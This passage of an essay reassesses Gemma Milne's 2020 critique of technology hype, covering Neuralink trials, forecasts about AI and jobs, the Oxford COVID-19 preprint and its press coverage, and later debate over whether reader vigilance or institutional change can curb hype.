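So far the only users are patients. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind meant to supply the main evidence for approval. Dent reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) that the trial would involve people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Silverman adds in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work. The company hasn't said how many people the new trial will include or how long it will last, and the regulator hasn't approved the implant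 for sale.

UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes seven paralysed people who received Neuralink's device at a London hospital in late 2025. In February 2026, a competitor, Paradromics, began recruiting for an early trial of an implant to restore speech. According to its page *Clinical Study*, none of the leading companies has approval to sell a permanent implant.

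Musk hasn't given up on merging humans with machines. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, who can move a cursor with his mind. Vance reports that Musk thinks Arbaugh may foreshadow such a merger. Milne called this a "very far future vision" in 2020, and it still is one, so her distinction between vision and current reality has held up well here.

### Milne's view of AI six years on

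Milne's theory has held up less well for AI. She ranked AI as the most overhyped field because people talked about it most. But the amount of talk doesn't show how exaggerated it was, since people can discuss a technology constantly and still underestimate it.

Her description of AI as narrow is now out of date. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software and solve research-level mathematics. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Only assisting, not driving" is also out of date, since a person may set an agent's goal and leave it to choose the steps. Milne did say that her account of the robot dogs applied for now, so later developments don't make it false. But a reader who concluded from it that AI was no threat to jobs would have been badly prepared.

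Milne's claims about responsibility don't depend on AI being weak. A company that gives an accountant's work to an AI agent has still chosen to do so, and can choose whether to retrain the accountant. Those choices matter more as the software improves, because executives have little to decide until it can do the job.

Critics of AI hype still combine claims about what AI can do with claims about the purposes people develop it for. LSE's *Don't Believe the Hype About AI Job Displacement* (2026) introduces a podcast in which Kate Vredenburgh and Lauren Wong argue that AI isn't good enough to replace people at their jobs, and that even if it were, people could develop it to support workers instead. Their first argument weakens as models improve, although a job usually involves more than the tasks an agent can finish. Better models don't weaken the second. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your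 Job, Your Brain*, Bender and Hanna say that chatbots rest on a "parlor trick" and that the people selling AI want to cut labour costs and concentrate power. The claim about motives could be true even if the claim about chatbots is false.

The public debate about jobs in 2026 still relies heavily on forecasts and on companies' explanations of their own layoffs. Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it hasn't passed yet. If AI washing is common, a layoff notice that mentions AI is weak evidence of what the software can do. Better evidence would be the number of accountants a firm employs a year or two after adopting AI, compared with similar firms that did not adopt it.

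A reader in 2020 would have had trouble telling an inflated claim about AI and jobs from one that was correct but premature, because both describe something AI couldn't yet do. Milne's distinction between vision and reality gives limited help, since "robots are going to steal your jobs" is openly about the future. Showing that engineers choreograph a robot dog refutes a claim about what robots can do now, but it doesn't refute the forecast about jobs.

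Claims about brain implants are easier to judge than forecasts about jobs because implants must pass through trials and approval, and anyone can look up how far a device has got. Job forecasts have no such stages, so readers need a date and a measurable result to judge them. Suleyman's forecast at least gives a date, unlike the line about robots.

The reader could also have looked at how fast the technology was improving. In January 2020, three months before the book appeared, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more data. This was a reason to doubt that AI would stay narrow, though it wasn't evidence of how employers would use AI.

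## Milne's advice to readers and whether it is enough

### What to do with a headline

Milne doesn't expect readers to research every claim they meet. She told the FUTURES Podcast that nobody needs to borrow twenty books on fusion each time a headline mentions it. Most of what she recommends takes a second or two, and her suggestions fit into a short procedure:

1. Pause before reacting. The headline writer wants an emotional response, so notice it, then open the article and look for what the headline left out.
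2. Ask who is speaking, on what platform, and whether they are selling something or campaigning for it.
3. Ask what the claim depends on.
4. Follow the money. Look for revenue as well as investment, as with the satellite companies behind the talk of space hotels.
5. Distrust quick marks of authority, such as a large following, a blue tick or a place on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list, for which anyone can apply.
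6. Take longer before sharing, because a message does more harm once it spreads. A reader with doubts can add a comment to the post.

Milne would probably object to calling her advice a recipe. When a listener asked for a surefire way to judge a speaker's integrity, she recommended critical thinking, which "is not a framework" but a habit of checking credentials, comparing sources and asking where money and power flow.

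Milne knows that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines ask questions similar to the ones she recommends, and she says she isn't telling anyone to distrust experts. Her ideal reader finds a claim interesting, doesn't assume that it is wrong, and looks for other sources. Learning that a vaccine researcher takes industry money is only a reason for suspicion. A denier might stop there, but Milne's reader would check whether researchers without that money got the same result.

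Milne asks scientists and companies to label which of their statements describe the present and which describe hopes, to explain the system around a product, and to correct people who misread them. She thinks explaining the system takes only a little more effort than telling a simple story. That may be true in an interview, but a five-minute pitch leaves little time to explain supply chains. Of the three requests, the last is the easiest for outsiders to check, because corrections leave a record.

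### The Oxford preprint

In 2020 Milne often returned to one example, the Oxford preprint on how far the coronavirus had already spread in the UK. In *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues (2020) used a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into people who can still catch a virus, people who have it and people who have recovered. They had no direct measurements of how many people had caught the coronavirus, so they worked backwards from the first deaths in the UK and Italy.

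For this they needed to know what share of the population was vulnerable to severe disease and how likely a severely ill person was to die. Earlier studies supported their figure for the risk of death, but nobody knew the vulnerable share, so they tried several values for it. The smaller the share, the more infections it takes to produce the same number of deaths. In *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*, a bulletin for a group of actuaries, McDonald read the UK results off the researchers' chart.

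| Assumed share of the population vulnerable to severe disease | Share that had caught the virus by 19 March 2020 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5% |
| 1% | up to 40% |
| 0.1% | up to 68% |

The researchers had chosen scenarios that matched the UK's first 144 deaths, so those deaths gave no reason to prefer 68% to 5%.

On 24 March the Financial Times ran the headline "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population". The Evening Standard, the Daily Mail and The Sun later picked up the story, according to Live Science's *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?*. City A.M.'s *Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population, according to experts* added that the results, if confirmed, suggested that fewer than one in a thousand infected people needed hospital treatment. City A.M.'s statement is logically sound, but a reader would take the hospital figure for a result. The researchers had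 assumed something very close to that figure to reach their highest estimate.

Other scientists replied quickly. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects experts' comments for journalists, published eight responses. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute called the research good but answered "No" when asked whether it showed that over half the population had caught the virus. Paul Hunter of the University of East Anglia objected that the model gave everyone in the country an equal chance of meeting everyone else, and thought it deserved little credibility. According to Sayburn's BMJ news report, *Covid-19*, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London told MPs on 25 March that tests of whole Italian villages had found nothing near the Oxford scenario.

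The most useful reply was a letter to the Financial Times. Milne remembered it appearing a week after the article, but Ahmed (2020) was already quoting it on 26 March in *Oxford Model Touting ‘Herd Immunity’ was Promoted by PR Agency*. Its signatories pointed out that 10,905 of Lombardy's roughly 10 million people had gone to hospital with the virus. That is 0.108% of the whole population, including everyone who had not caught it, so the 0.1% assumption had already failed there.

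Antibody surveys later produced estimates far below the headline figure of 68%. For *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (2021), Ward, Atchison and colleagues obtained home test results from more than 100,000 adults between 20 June and 13 July 2020. They estimated that 6.0% of adults in England had antibodies, and 13.0% in London. Antibodies can fade after about three months, so the survey may have missed some early infections, but the 68% figure could be correct only if the survey had missed about nine in ten of them.

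Stored blood avoids much of this problem. *Tracking the incidence and risk factors for SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports tests on over 11,000 samples taken during antenatal care in north-west London in 2019 and 2020. The estimated share with antibodies rose from 1% before mid-February 2020 to 17% in September.

Deaths provide a check that doesn't depend on antibodies. If only 0.1% of England's 56.3 million people, or about 56,000, had been vulnerable, more than half of them would have had to die by mid-July to account for the 30,180 confirmed deaths that Ward and colleagues counted outside care homes.

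### Which questions would have helped

Asking who was speaking would have made most readers more confident. The researchers worked at Oxford, the newspaper was respectable, and neither was selling a treatment, so there was no revenue to follow. Milne's warning about marks of authority would have given readers a reason not to rely on Oxford's name, but it would also have applied to the critics, who were mostly professors too. One of them ran an institute that gave Oxford as its affiliation.

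Milne blames the newspaper for reporting a preprint without its context. But asking who had promoted the work would have turned up a press contact, whom her account leaves out. The researchers' draft named Cairbre Sugrue, who runs a technology PR agency, so somebody had prepared for coverage before other scientists could comment. The draft also carried a warning that it was "not final".

Ahmed went further, tracing Sugrue's connections through an innovation consultancy to the Ministry of Defence and the government's behavioural science unit. Milne tells readers to ask where power flows, and Ahmed did, but these connections have no bearing on how many people were vulnerable to the virus. The Lombardy figures do, and they appear further down the same article. A reader who stopped at the connections would have been suspicious of the study without knowing what was wrong with it.

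Milne's best question here is what the claim depends on. The researchers answered it themselves, writing that their approach "rests on the assumption that only a very small proportion" of people risked needing hospital care. But a lay reader who found that sentence still wouldn't have known whether 0.1% was too low. The reader could check with a single division, but only after thinking of Lombardy and finding the numbers.

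In practice, most readers needed experts to do this for them, and the experts took no more than two days. Milne's advice to wait before sharing would therefore have worked best, provided readers waited days rather than a second.

One of the researchers also followed her advice to producers. On 25 March, José Lourenço said in One Health Poultry Hub's *Hub disease modellers' findings reinforce urgent need for reliable immunity read-outs* (2020) that the results "are not forecasts of the current situation" in either country. But the abstract on the preprint server medRxiv, dated a day later, still said the results suggested that "significant levels of herd immunity" had already built up in both. Herd immunity means that enough people are immune to slow a virus's spread. The researchers' own abstract therefore gave some support to journalists who took the paper as a claim about the present.

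### Whether vigilance can work

Milne admitted on the podcast that her approach was idealistic. She can't persuade everyone to think before sharing, but she suggested that a modest number of careful people might be enough to curb hype, and said somebody should test this.

Rough arithmetic shows when she could be right. Suppose each person who shares a story prompts 1.5 others to share it. If a third of them hold back, each share leads to only one more, and the story stops growing. If each share prompts three others, two thirds must hold back. This only covers stories that readers pass to one another. The Oxford story reached people through several newspapers at once, and readers could not have prevented that by holding back.

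Milne also offers no evidence that her questions improve anyone's judgement. A fair trial would give trained and untrained readers a mix of sound and exaggerated claims and record how many of each they believed. Suppose training cut belief in exaggerated claims from 50% to 30%, but cut belief in sound ones from 80% to 60%. The trained readers would be more suspicious but no better at telling the claims apart, yet the training would appear to work if the trial used only exaggerated claims.

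Two claims from the spring of 2020 are well suited to such a trial. About a week after the Oxford story, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that between 1.2% and 5.4% of the UK population had caught the virus by 28 March, according to The Irish Times' *‘One in 15 people’ in London may already have coronavirus*. This estimate also came from a famous university and reached the public through newspapers, but it fits the later surveys far better. A reader who had learned from the Oxford case to dismiss academics' estimates would have dismissed this one too.

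The main objection to Milne's advice is that careful reading does nothing to reduce the advantage organisations have over readers. A company can pay people to spend weeks on a message that a reader sees for a second. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a co-founder of the research group Hype Studies, told Hendrix (2026) that people differ greatly in their capacity to create hype and in their access to platforms.

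Milne did consider regulation. She thought complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, could work when hype amounted to misinformation. But she said hype is often just loud, or true and taken out of context, which is hard to write a rule against.

### From readers to institutions

By 2021 Milne had accepted much of this objection. In her essay for Kaltheuner's collection she still recommends critical thinking, but says that critical thinking is "not enough" to limit how much hype people produce. She asks builders, policymakers, researchers, commentators and investors to face their own complicity, with "possibly a pinch of low-level shame". She wants academia to stop making careers depend on constant publication, and she asks for cautious pitches, experts who admit uncertainty and "more boring AI".

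This plan's weakness is that it depends on restraint from the people who, as Milne herself says, arguably benefit most from silence. A startup that pitches cautiously may lose investment to rivals that boast. Universities have less to fear, since the British studies of press releases found no clear gain in coverage from exaggeration. So a change of culture might begin more easily in university press offices than among startups.

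She also argues that hype about technology has "no place in serious policy deliberations" about how to regulate it. Officials could apply this by asking companies for evidence of what a product does now. Forecasts are harder, because regulators have to plan for technology that doesn't exist yet, and someone would have to decide which predictions count as hype. A company could also use the rule to dismiss an early warning about its product as hype.

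Milne's later work has focused more on institutions. She did doctoral research on corporate futurism, and University of Glasgow's *Dr Gemma Milne* lists her as a lecturer who studies how deep tech is funded and who owns the results. Her projects in 2026 include supply chains for quantum technology, new kinds of research organisation and the history of intellectual property in deep tech. This work bears on the incentives behind hype, which her advice to readers did not address. A laboratory that can pay for ten years of work without selling a story to investors has less reason to exaggerate.

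Her public talks changed in a similar way. Bakken & Bæck's *On hype* describes an online event in May 2023 at which she asked whether people were comfortable with "hype itself having value". In September 2025 she gave the opening keynote at the Hype Studies Conference in Barcelona. The organisers' announcement, Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Hype and the Age of Badness* (2025), presented hype as a force that can legitimise political and economic agendas.

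With 20 co-authors, Milne also wrote a 2026 position paper proposing a field called Critical Hype Studies. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues argue that hype is "not mere exaggeration or distortion, but a structuring condition" bound up with funding, legitimacy and power. They mean that hype influences which futures people consider possible and worth paying for. This is a real change from Milne's 2020 definition of hype as exaggerated publicity, although a paper with so many authors may not match her own view exactly.

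The new definition covers cases that the old one misses. A funding agency might support only quantum projects because everyone expects quantum computing to matter, even if no applicant has exaggerated. But the new definition is harder to test. Researchers can look for exaggeration by comparing a press release with the journal article behind it, but to show that hype shaped a budget, they would need to know what the agency would have funded without it. Galanos and colleagues still see a role for the reader and recommend teaching "hype literacy", which is close to what Milne set out to do in the book.

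### The case against talking about hype

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and argue that hardly any of the problems with AI would disappear if the false promises did. They accept that correcting falsehoods matters and admire many of the people who do it. But they think critics should talk about something other than hype, because the word draws attention to whether a tool works and away from what its owners want it for.

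One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it could cancel over their speech. A critic of hype would point out that the software misidentifies people, but a more accurate system would still punish speech. Blix and Glimmer argue that if the aim is to frighten people into silence, mistakes help, because then anyone could be targeted.

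Milne had partly anticipated this. She told the podcast that people should ask whether they want a technology and whether those in power are making the right decisions, and that these questions matter more than whether hype is good or bad. She also complained that saying robots steal jobs excuses executives. Milne thinks people reach these questions by seeing through hype, while Blix and Glimmer fear that people stop once they have exposed the lie. Jascha Bareis, another founder of Hype Studies, raised a related problem with Hendrix: criticising a sensational claim also gives it more attention.

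Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages shows where exposing hype helps and where it doesn't. They say employers can hold down pay by threatening to replace workers with AI, even if the AI does the job badly. If the threat is a bluff, a worker who knows what the software can't do is in a better position to refuse a pay cut. But they compare AI to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over their markets by being cheap enough, not by being better. Where customers will accept worse work at a lower price, the threat is real, and knowing the software's faults won't protect anyone's wages.
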